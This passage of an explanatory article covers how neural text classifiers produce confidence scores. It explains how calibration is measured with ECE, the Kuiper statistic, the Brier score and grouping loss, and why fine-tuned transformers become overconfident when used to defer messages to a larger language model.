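# Calibrated confidence in neural text classifiers and its use in deferring to a stronger model

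## How a text classifier produces a confidence, and what deferring means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort support requests or file patents under technical subclasses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and with each label they output a confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to that label. A common design accepts the label when the confidence is high and otherwise passes the text to a larger model that uses more computation. This is called deferral, and a sequence of models arranged this way, in order of increasing computation, is called a cascade.

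Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, trace cascades to the image detectors that Viola and Jones built in 2001. In such vision systems, simple classifiers first rule out the easy negative cases, and classifiers that need more computation run only on the rest. Language models have made the same arrangement attractive for text because large models cost so much more to run than small ones. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, estimates that a decision by a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much as one by a small specialised model, depending on model size and how the operator serves it.

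The running example is an online business that uses a small model to sort customer messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants, so that each message reaches the right team or triggers the right automatic reply. A large language model can do the same sorting from a prompt that lists the intents, for a fee per call. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) timed such a pair in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* The small model, RoBERTa, took 2.4 milliseconds per message on their own hardware, at no marginal cost. The large one, Claude Haiku 4.5, took a median of 981 milliseconds through Anthropic's interface and cost 25 cents per thousand calls.

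### From a message to a confidence

Suppose a customer writes, "I was charged twice for the same order." The steps from this message to a confidence are easiest to follow in BERT, the network that RoBERTa and many other small classifiers are based on. In *BERT* (2018), the program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front of them. It then turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) that encodes the token and its position.

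Twelve transformer layers follow. Each one recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the others, on both sides, so the vector for "charged" depends on "twice". After the last layer, the vector at the classification token serves as a summary of the whole message. This vector is the representation, written $h$ below.

A linear layer turns the representation into one raw score per label. For label $k$ it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

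$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed scale. To read them as probabilities, a program needs numbers that are all positive and sum to one, and the softmax function supplies them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The name comes from Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, who saw the function as a smooth version of simply picking the largest score. With four intents and some invented logits, the calculation for the message about the double charge looks like this:

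| Intent | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.794 |
| Refund status | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.177 |
| Lost card | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.024 |
| Delivery date | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.005 |

The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence:

$$c = \max_k p_k$$

Here the confidence $c$ is 0.79. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definition. Some systems instead use $1 - c$, which they call the uncertainty and which carries the same information.

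Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes which label ranks first. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would leave the table's last column unchanged. Doubling all four increases those differences, which keeps "duplicate charge" on top but raises its confidence from 0.79 to 0.95. Two networks can therefore assign the same label to every message and still produce very different confidences. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the labels are right.

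The formula also divides all the probability among the listed labels. A message that fits none of them still gets a label, with a confidence of at least $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. An "other" category helps only to the extent that its training examples resemble the later messages that fit no other label. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 intents from CLINC150, a public benchmark of short requests, and it classified new messages for those intents with 96.8% accuracy. Its accuracy on messages for another 75 intents was zero because it could not output their labels.

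### What fine-tuning changes

BERT's makers first trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mostly by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network predict them. To turn it into a classifier, engineers add the linear layer and fine-tune the network on labelled examples of one task. Starting from the pretrained weights, they adjust all the parameters together to raise the log-probability of the correct label. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes this objective. For 150 intents, the added layer holds about 115,000 weights, compared with 110 million parameters in the network beneath it.

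The size of each logit's adjustment depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. Bridle's paper shows that this derivative is the probability the network gave the label minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. If "duplicate charge" is correct, the derivative is 0.794 − 1, or about −0.21, for its logit and +0.18 for "refund status". Training moves each logit against its derivative, so the logit for "duplicate charge" goes up and the one for "refund status" goes down. Backpropagation uses the same derivatives to adjust the earlier layers, which changes the representation.

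That change is concentrated near the output. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compared BERT's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning and found that most of the difference arose in the top layers and very little near the input. Even in the higher layers, the fine-tuned space still resembles the original; *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.5 between the two. Fine-tuning does move the classes further apart. In *DirectProbe* (2021), on one semantic-role task, the smallest distance between clusters of differently labelled examples in the last layer grew from 0.78 to 4.23, while the best accuracy that a classifier reached on those vectors rose only from 77.5% to 81.6%. These measurements come from linguistic benchmarks, so the exact figures may not carry over to a customer inbox.

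An engineer can replace the linear layer with another classifier, such as a logistic regression or a rule that looks up the nearest known examples. To do this, they freeze the network, compute $h$ once for each labelled message and fit the new classifier to those vectors. A small classifier fitted this way is called a probe. Rafe and Das fitted a logistic regression to the output of a small sentence encoder and got 94.8% of the CLINC150 intents right, against 94.0% for a fully fine-tuned BERT and 95.3% for the larger DeBERTa. The logistic regression did much worse on a set of social media posts labelled by emotion, where it reached 67.5% and the fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 93.8%. Some of that gap may be due to the difference in size between the encoders rather than to fine-tuning.

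The vector can also come from a layer before the last. In *DirectProbe*, the accuracy a classifier could reach on BERT's vectors rose and then fell from layer to layer. Generative models also have usable representations. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) took the vector that the language model Mistral-7B computes at the last token of its prompt and compared it with the vectors of known examples of the predicted intent. This improved the detection of messages that belong to no intent by more than 5%. A second classifier on the same representation produces its own logits, and therefore its own confidence, so adding one might fix a bad confidence without retraining the network.

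### Answer, abstain or defer

Given a label and a confidence of 0.79, the business has three options. It can answer, which means acting on the label and sending the message to the billing team. It can abstain and let no model decide. Or it can defer to the large model and act on the label it returns.

A system can abstain in different ways. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a banking-style system in which a classifier with about 60 million parameters handles each query, and the program may ask the user to rephrase when the classifier's confidence is 0.85 or lower. In other systems, a member of staff takes over. If a system defers instead, the customer still gets an automatic decision, which can also be wrong.

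Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put all three options into one system and score it by a single quantity to minimise:

$$R = P(\text{error without abstention}) + \lambda_c\, E[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\, P(\text{abstention})$$

The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$ reflect how much computation and human work, respectively, the operator would accept to avoid an error. A business that pays its support staff well and loses little on a misrouted message would set $\lambda_a$ high and rarely abstain.

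The simplest deferral rule calls the large model whenever the confidence $c$ is below a threshold $\tau$. A longer cascade repeats the test at each model until one is confident enough or the last one is reached. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) instead ranks all the patents by $1 - c$ and sends a fixed share, the most uncertain ones, to the language model. Because the share is fixed, the bill is known in advance and only the order of the confidences matters. Their actual values matter under a preset threshold, where the bill depends on how many messages fall below it.

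What a cascade gains in accuracy follows from an identity that Rafe and Das state. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the small model alone, $e$ the share of messages it defers, and $\Delta$ the accuracy of the large model minus that of the small one on the deferred messages. Then

$$A_{\text{cascade}} = A_1 + e\,\Delta$$

The large model's overall accuracy does not appear in it. Rodrigues and Vas's results show how much this matters. On their full CLINC150 test of 5,500 messages, RoBERTa (89.1% accuracy) and Claude Haiku (88.5%) were statistically tied, so Claude, the "stronger" model, was no stronger on average. But the two models made different errors. RoBERTa was right on 96.0% of the messages that belonged to one of the 150 intents, compared with 89.2% for Claude. Of the 1,000 messages that belonged to none of the intents, RoBERTa correctly identified 58.1% and Claude 85.6%.

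Suppose a rule deferred exactly those 1,000 messages. Then $e$ is 0.18, $\Delta$ is 27.5 points, and the cascade reaches 94.1%, five points above either model alone. A million messages would cost about 45 dollars, compared with 250 dollars for sending everything to Claude. Deferring the same number of messages at random would cost the same but would not improve accuracy. The 94.1% is only an illustration, because no real confidence score picks out the right messages so cleanly.

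Elsewhere the large language model is consistently better. Arora and colleagues at Amazon tested six datasets of real customer queries, with few training examples for many intents. Their small model averaged an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 0.66, against 0.74 for Claude 3 Haiku, and ran about 56 times as fast. They then called the language model only when the small model was uncertain. On the datasets where test queries resembled the training data, this system came within about 2 points of the language model's score at roughly half its delay. They measured uncertainty by running the small model several times with random parts of it switched off and taking the variance of its answers, rather than by using the softmax confidence.

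In all of these systems, the small model's output determines which messages go to the large model, before anyone knows what the large model would answer. Engineers disagree about how accurate the small model's confidence must be. Fanconi and van der Schaar hold that good deferral depends critically on accurate confidence, and they correct their models' scores with 100 labelled examples before using those scores to defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, observe that thresholding the plain softmax confidence often works remarkably well, although that confidence contains no information about the large model's errors.

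What must be true of the small model's confidence for it to be a good basis for deciding when to call the large model? It may need to be calibrated, so that 80% of the labels given with confidence 0.8 are right. It may only need to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones, whatever its exact values. It is also possible that neither property is enough, because the best rule compares the small model's chance of being right with the large model's.

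## What calibration is and how it is measured

A classifier is calibrated when, among all the labels to which it gives a certain confidence, the share that are right equals that confidence. A single label cannot show whether a confidence of 0.8 was accurate, because that confidence allows for one error in five. But if a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to ten thousand labels and only half of them are right, its confidence in those labels is too high.

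The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, trace it to W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, who proposed in 1906 that every forecast carry a number for its reliability. Cooke checked 1,951 of his own forecasts. Of those he marked as almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those he gave "normal probability" and 78.7% of those he marked as doubtful. His marks were not probabilities, so he could check that they were in the right order but not that they had the right values. Under the modern criterion, which requires probabilities, 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain should turn out wet in the long run (Dawid, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*).

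For a classifier, write $y$ for the correct label, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted one and $c$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The probability on the left is taken over the messages the classifier receives, so calibration depends on the messages as well as on the network. A network that is calibrated on one company's inbox may not be calibrated on another's.

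### The top label and the other labels

This definition involves only the probability of the predicted label. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls it top-label calibration and compares it with two stricter conditions. Classwise calibration applies the test to each label separately. For example, among all messages to which the classifier gives "refund status" a probability of 0.2, 20% must be about a refund, whether or not that is the top label. Joint calibration applies the test to the whole list of probabilities, so among messages with the same list, every label must occur as often as the list implies.

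Top-label calibration can hide errors that classwise calibration would expose. Suppose a classifier predicts "duplicate charge" for some messages and "lost card" for an equal number, always with confidence 0.8. If 90% of the "duplicate charge" labels and 70% of the "lost card" labels are right, then 80% are right overall and the top label is calibrated, but classwise calibration fails for both labels. The difference matters to a business that loses much more from mishandling a lost card than from mishandling a duplicate charge.

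The stricter conditions need more data. The CLINC150 test set has 4,500 messages for its 150 intents, or 30 per intent on average, which is too few to compare probabilities with frequencies label by label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had the same problem with 50 images per class and used the top label instead. A rule for accepting a label or deferring usually uses only the top label's probability, so from here on "calibrated" means top-label calibrated unless otherwise stated.

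### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Calibration is defined by the share of labels that are right at each exact confidence, but hardly any two messages get exactly the same confidence from a network, so researchers group similar confidences. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, researchers collect many predictions whose correct answers are known, sort them into ranges of confidence (called bins), compute the share that are right in each bin, and plot that share against the bin's average confidence. Machine learning researchers call this plot a reliability diagram. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, since fewer labels are right than the confidence implies, and a point above it means underconfidence.

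The diagram leaves out how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may concern three messages or three thousand. Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the number into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of the bin's labels that are correct, and conf is the average confidence across the bin. The psychologists Adams and Adams used the same weighted average in 1961, under the name "mean absolute discrepancy score", to grade people's confidence in their own answers.

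Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 of them, and 51 of those are right. It assigns a confidence of 0.70 to the other 40, and 26 of those are right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. When the largest gap matters more than the average one, engineers can report it instead. Guo and colleagues call this the maximum calibration error, and here it is 0.10.

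For comparison, Lichtenstein and colleagues describe more than 16,800 rain forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau issued in 1967 and 1968 for the period immediately ahead. The forecast probabilities had a mean absolute error of only 0.03, which rose to 0.05 for forecasts further ahead.

### How the bins change the result

The ECE of 0.08 does not depend much on the bins, because the classifier was overconfident at both confidence levels. Suppose instead that 34 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 had been right. The classifier would then be underconfident by 0.15 on those and still overconfident by 0.10 on the other 60. With bins of width 0.1, the two groups fall into different bins, and the ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. With bins of width 0.5, they fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE for the same predictions is zero.

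Conversely, narrow bins can inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences all lie very close to 0.8 and each bin holds one prediction, a right label has a gap of 0.2 and a wrong one a gap of 0.8. The expected ECE is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, although the true calibration error is zero. Chance alone still produces an average gap of about 0.10 with ten predictions per bin and about 0.03 with a hundred.

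Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that binning cannot avoid this trade-off. They weight each bin by its width, but the same reasoning applies when bins are weighted by their number of predictions. If the bins get narrower as the test set grows, so that the number of predictions per bin stays bounded, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated classifier levels off above zero, at what they call a noise floor. If the bins stay wide, the noise fades, but errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. In their simulations with 32,768 predictions, the result still varied widely with the number of bins, and no number was clearly right. They also point out that an analyst who can choose the bins can choose a flattering result, which is especially worrying if a regulator limits calibration error.

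### The Kuiper statistic

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a measure without bins, the Kuiper statistic. The procedure sorts the predictions from the lowest confidence to the highest and keeps a running total, starting at zero. Each prediction adds $1 - c$ to the total if the label is right and subtracts $c$ if it is wrong. In symbols, with $r_j$ equal to 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one,

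$$C_0 = 0, \qquad C_j = C_{j-1} + \frac{r_j - c_j}{n}, \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max(C_0, \dots, C_n) - \min(C_0, \dots, C_n)$$

If the classifier is calibrated, the running total fluctuates around zero. It drifts downwards over ranges of confidence where the classifier is overconfident and upwards where it is underconfident. The statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. It equals the largest surplus or shortfall of correct labels over any continuous range of confidences, as a share of all predictions.

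In the original example, the 40 predictions at 0.70 should have produced 28 right labels but produced 26, so the total falls to −0.02. The 60 at 0.95 should have produced 57 but produced 51, lowering the total to −0.08. The Kuiper statistic is therefore about 0.08, the same as the ECE, though its exact value depends slightly on the order of the predictions within each group. In the altered example, the total rises to 0.06 and returns to zero, so the statistic is about 0.06, whereas the ECE was 0.12 or zero depending on the bins. The two measures agree when all the errors run in one direction. Otherwise, the Kuiper statistic reflects only the stretch of predictions with the largest net error and is lower than an ECE with narrow bins.

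Another advantage is that statisticians know how large the Kuiper statistic is by chance. For a perfectly calibrated classifier and a large test set, its average is about 1.6 times

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(1-c_j)}$$

For the 100 predictions above, $\sigma$ is about 0.034, so chance alone would give a statistic of roughly 0.05. The observed 0.08 is higher, but much of it could be noise. With 10,000 predictions in the same proportions, chance would give only about 0.005. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains how to turn this comparison into a significance test. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that nobody knew the sampling behaviour of any calibration measure then in use.

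The choice of measure can affect which method looks better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) computed both ECE and the Kuiper statistic for language models that grade other models' answers. For one small model, Llama 8B, they compared confidence based on the agreement among ten sampled verdicts with confidence from a probe on the model's hidden states, using the JudgeBench benchmark. The probe was clearly better by ECE, at 0.119 against 0.193, but the two methods almost tied by the Kuiper statistic, at 0.072 and 0.077. Their version of the Kuiper statistic weights each prediction by its confidence, so errors at high confidence count for more, which may explain part of the difference. They use Kuiper as the main measure because they consider it more stable.

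*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) goes further and calls ECE a popular yet poor metric for any finite data set. ECE's flaws may matter less than this suggests when choosing between ways of correcting a classifier, since the review of metrics reports that different measures rank the best correction methods similarly. A single ECE published without the number of bins and the size of the test set is much harder to interpret.

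### Accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a classifier can be well calibrated at 60% accuracy or badly calibrated at 99%. Calibration also does not guarantee discrimination, which is how well the confidence distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right label has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

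A classifier that always reports the base rate can be well calibrated but has no discrimination. In the example, 77 of the 100 labels were right. If the classifier had kept its labels but reported a confidence of 0.77 for every one, its confidence would have matched its accuracy and the ECE would be zero, but the confidence would not help tell easy messages from hard ones. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day. He is well calibrated, but that does not make his forecasts good. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly warns that a language model that states its confidence in words could appear well calibrated by always giving its average accuracy.

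The table compares four sets of confidences for the same 100 labels, 77 of which are correct. The ECE is computed with one bin for each distinct confidence.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.70, as in the example | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.1745 |
| 0.85 or 0.65, for the same two groups | 0 | 0.64 | 0.1675 |
| 0.77 for every label | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1771 |
| 0.55 if right, 0.45 if wrong | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.2025 |

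Replacing 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.70 with 0.65 removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the confidences stays the same. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that any correction that never reverses the order of two scores preserves the AUROC, apart from the effect of new ties. The last row is an artificial extreme in which the confidences are far from the actual accuracy, yet a threshold at 0.5 would pick out all 23 errors and no correct predictions.

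### The Brier score

The last column of the table combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade forecasts that a forecaster could not exploit. Under many grading schemes, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed, forecasters could improve their marks by announcing something other than what they believed. His score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over the forecasts. For a classifier's confidence in its top label, the usual form is

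$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j - r_j)^2$$

which runs from 0, the best value, to 1. Brier's original sum over all outcomes runs from 0 to 2.

To see why nobody can play this system, suppose a label has a true chance $q$ of being right and the classifier reports $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The classifier cannot influence $q(1-q)$, and $(c-q)^2$ is smallest when $c$ equals $q$, so the best report is the true chance. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not proper. For any $q$ above one half, its expected value is lowest when the classifier reports 1, so it rewards false certainty.

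Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is also strictly proper, and fine-tuning minimises it. Fine-tuned classifiers can still be miscalibrated, because the guarantee that comes with strict propriety applies to the average loss over all the messages a classifier could receive, while fine-tuning minimises the average over a limited set of examples.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, reject it as a training objective because a predictor can reach a perfect ECE by ignoring its input and following the overall label frequencies. The Brier score penalises such a predictor. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The best constant forecast, a 30% chance of rain every time, would have scored 0.42 on his scale, worse than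 the actual forecasts' 0.19.

The score splits into a part for calibration and a part called refinement. Group the predictions by confidence, and let $a(c)$ be the share of right labels at confidence $c$. The algebra above, with $a(c)$ in place of $q$, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(c - a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

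Refinement is low when the groups have accuracies close to 0 or 1, that is, when the confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. In the first row of the table, calibration contributes 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007 and refinement the remaining 0.1675. Correcting the confidences removes only the 0.007. The constant 0.77 has no calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.1771, so its total is worse than the overconfident classifier's 0.1745. An engineer choosing between the two by ECE would pick the constant, which cannot rank messages.

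When a system uses only the order of the confidences, the AUROC is more informative than either the ECE or the Brier score. The classifier in the last row, for example, gives every correct prediction a higher confidence than every wrong one, yet it has the worst Brier score of the four, 0.2025, all of which is calibration error.

### Grouping loss

A classifier can be calibrated even if its confidence is wrong for almost every message. Suppose it gives every message a confidence of 0.8. Half of the messages are of a kind it classifies correctly 95% of the time, and the other half are of a kind it classifies correctly 65% of the time. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 15 percentage points too low for the first half and 15 too high for the second. Grouping loss measures the error that comes from giving the same confidence to messages that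 the classifier is not equally likely to get right.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a language model that is much more likely to be right about the capitals of American states than about citations for theorems in functional analysis. Its confidences could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet still be perfectly calibrated over both together. The paper pursues a remedy called multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many groups of questions as well as overall.

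Perez-Lebel and colleagues build on a result of Kull and Flach from 2015, which divides refinement into two parts. Let $q$ be the true chance that the label of a particular message is right. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(c - a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(a(c) - q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The grouping loss is the variance of the true chances among messages with the same confidence. In the example, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. If nothing else about a message affects its true chance, the irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.1375. The three losses add up to 0.16.

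Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that rescaling the confidence can reduce only the calibration term. If the confidence is 0.8 for every message, a rescaling formula must produce the same number for every message. Reducing the grouping loss requires more information about the message. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that a separate correction for each region of the feature space keeps a classifier calibrated and never increases its grouping loss. In the example, a correction based on the kind of message would change the confidence to 0.95 for one kind and 0.65 for the other, which would eliminate the grouping loss.

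A single message may not have a "true chance" at all. Dawid raises this doubt about the weather. Defining the true probability of rain on a given day would require a collection of days that are identical in every relevant respect, and he questions whether anyone could assemble one or whether forecasters would agree on which days to include. The difficulty is sharper for text, because if each exact wording has only one correct intent, every label is either right or wrong, $q$ is always 1 or 0, and the whole refinement term becomes grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado avoid the problem by defining every term relative to a stated amount of information. For example, "please cancel it" may be truly ambiguous given the message alone, but it may not be once the customer's order history is also known, and some of the irreducible loss then becomes reducible. Grouping loss then measures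 how much relevant information the confidence leaves out, and it doesn't require a single true probability for each message.

### Estimating grouping loss in real networks

Since nobody can observe $q$, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort labelled test examples into bins by confidence. In each bin, they use some of the examples to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, on the representations from the network's penultimate layer. The tree divides the bin into regions with higher or lower accuracy. The researchers measure each region's accuracy on the remaining examples, because some of the differences between regions on the fitting examples would be due to chance. The variance of these accuracies around the bin's overall accuracy is the grouping loss that the regions account for.

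The measured accuracies of small regions differ by chance even when their true accuracies are equal, so the procedure subtracts the variance expected from chance. It also subtracts the variance due to binning, because a bin from 0.5 to 1.0 contains messages with different confidences, and their accuracies would differ even without grouping loss.

The remaining value is a lower bound, and can be a loose one, because accuracy may still vary among messages within a region. In the example with 95% and 65%, regions that separate the two kinds completely would give the full 0.0225. If each region instead held two messages of one kind for every one of the other, the regional accuracies would be 85% and 75%, and the estimate would be 0.0025, a ninth of the true value.

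Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary test photographs, but substantial grouping loss in most of the networks on 30,000 images that showed the same objects as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another after they corrected its average calibration. Its grouping loss was larger than its calibration loss. ViT L-16 was slightly more accurate and had a lower estimated grouping loss, so networks of similar accuracy can differ in grouping loss.

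For their text experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BART on questions from five of the ten topics in Yahoo Answers. The model received a question's title and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", and returned its confidence that the statement was true. They found grouping loss on the five topics left out of training, both before and after recalibration, but no evidence of it on the five training topics. The test split each bin into only two regions, so it could have missed finer differences among the training topics. It also covered only one text model. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later extended the study of grouping loss to generative language models.

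Both experiments suggest that grouping loss is most likely under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For the customer inbox, a good ECE on last year's messages is therefore weak evidence about this year's, since customers may now be asking about a new product. Even on a fresh sample, ECE could be good only because confidences that are too low on familiar messages cancel out confidences that are too high on unfamiliar ones. A deferral rule would then send the wrong messages to the large model.

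## Why fine-tuned transformers are overconfident

Published summaries disagree about whether fine-tuned transformers are calibrated. Roitman describes BERT-family models as moderately well calibrated without any correction and attributes this to fine-tuning on log loss, which is strictly proper and so should produce calibrated confidence. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on classifiers that can give one text several labels, describes the same family as poorly calibrated and often overconfident. Each description fits some of the measurements. Much seems to depend on the number of labelled examples, the length of training, and how closely new texts resemble the training examples.

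### When minimising log loss gives calibration

A network that reported the true probability for every message would have the lowest possible expected loss, but no real network gets that far. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, looked for a weaker condition that still guarantees calibration. Consider a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, that gives message $x$ a probability $f(x)$ of having label 1. Let $\kappa$ be any rule that replaces each output probability with another number, without looking at the message again. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, the classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if

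$$E[\ell(y, f(x))] \le E[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

In other words, no adjustment of the outputs alone can lower the loss. The loss itself may still be far from its minimum.

If the classifier is calibrated, a share $v$ of the messages with output $v$ have label 1. Because the loss is proper, $v$ is already the best number to report for that group, so no $\kappa$ can lower the loss. If the classifier is not calibrated, the share with label 1 differs from the output in some groups, and replacing the output with that share lowers the loss.

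In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the classifier gave 60 labels a confidence of 0.95, but only 85% of them were right. The average log loss for predicting whether each of those 60 labels is right is 0.49. Reporting a confidence of 0.85 instead would reduce it to 0.42.

Perfect calibration is too much to expect, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only gradual adjustments, meaning that similar outputs must receive similar corrections. The largest reduction in loss that such adjustments can achieve is the post-processing gap. For the squared loss,

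$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

where smCE, the smooth calibration error, is the largest average product of the error $y - f(x)$ and any gradually varying function of $f(x)$ with values between −1 and 1. If gradual adjustments could lower the squared loss by at most 0.0001, for example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss, with the adjustments applied to the logits.

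Błasiok and colleagues give an informal argument that deep networks are likely to meet this condition. A few extra layers can adjust a network's outputs, so a deep network can usually represent its own adjusted version, and training would probably have reached that version if it had a lower loss. Logistic regression lacks this flexibility, because its logit must be a linear function of the input. In their counterexample, the input is a single number $x$ and the two labels are equally common. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those with label 1 evenly from −1 to 3, so either label is equally likely between −1 and 1. The best-fitting logistic curve gives label 1 a probability of about 0.8 just below $x = 1$, where the true probability is 0.5, and almost the same just above it, where the true probability is 1. A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its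 log loss is higher, so minimising the loss does not produce it.

Like properness, the theorem concerns the loss on all possible messages, not on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues leave the difference between the two losses out of their proofs but use it to explain the history of image classifiers. Engineers trained older networks on small datasets until the networks fitted every example, so a low training loss did not guarantee a low loss on new images. Some newer networks train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same, and these networks tend to be well calibrated. Fine-tuning 110 million parameters on a few thousand customer messages looks more like the older practice.

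### Why the logits keep growing

Once a network labels every training example correctly, training can still lower its log loss by making it more confident. Multiplying all the logits by a number greater than one raises the probability of each predicted label, and because those labels are correct, the loss falls on every example. The loss approaches zero as the logits grow but never reaches it, so the gradient never becomes zero and training keeps widening the differences between logits.

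The classifier ranks the wrong label first for some new messages, and larger logits increase the loss on those errors. Suppose every training message has the same logits as the earlier message about the double charge, and "duplicate charge" is the correct label for all of them. Suppose also that among new messages with those logits, 80% are about a duplicate charge and 20% are about the status of a refund.

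| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Log loss on training messages | Log loss on new messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
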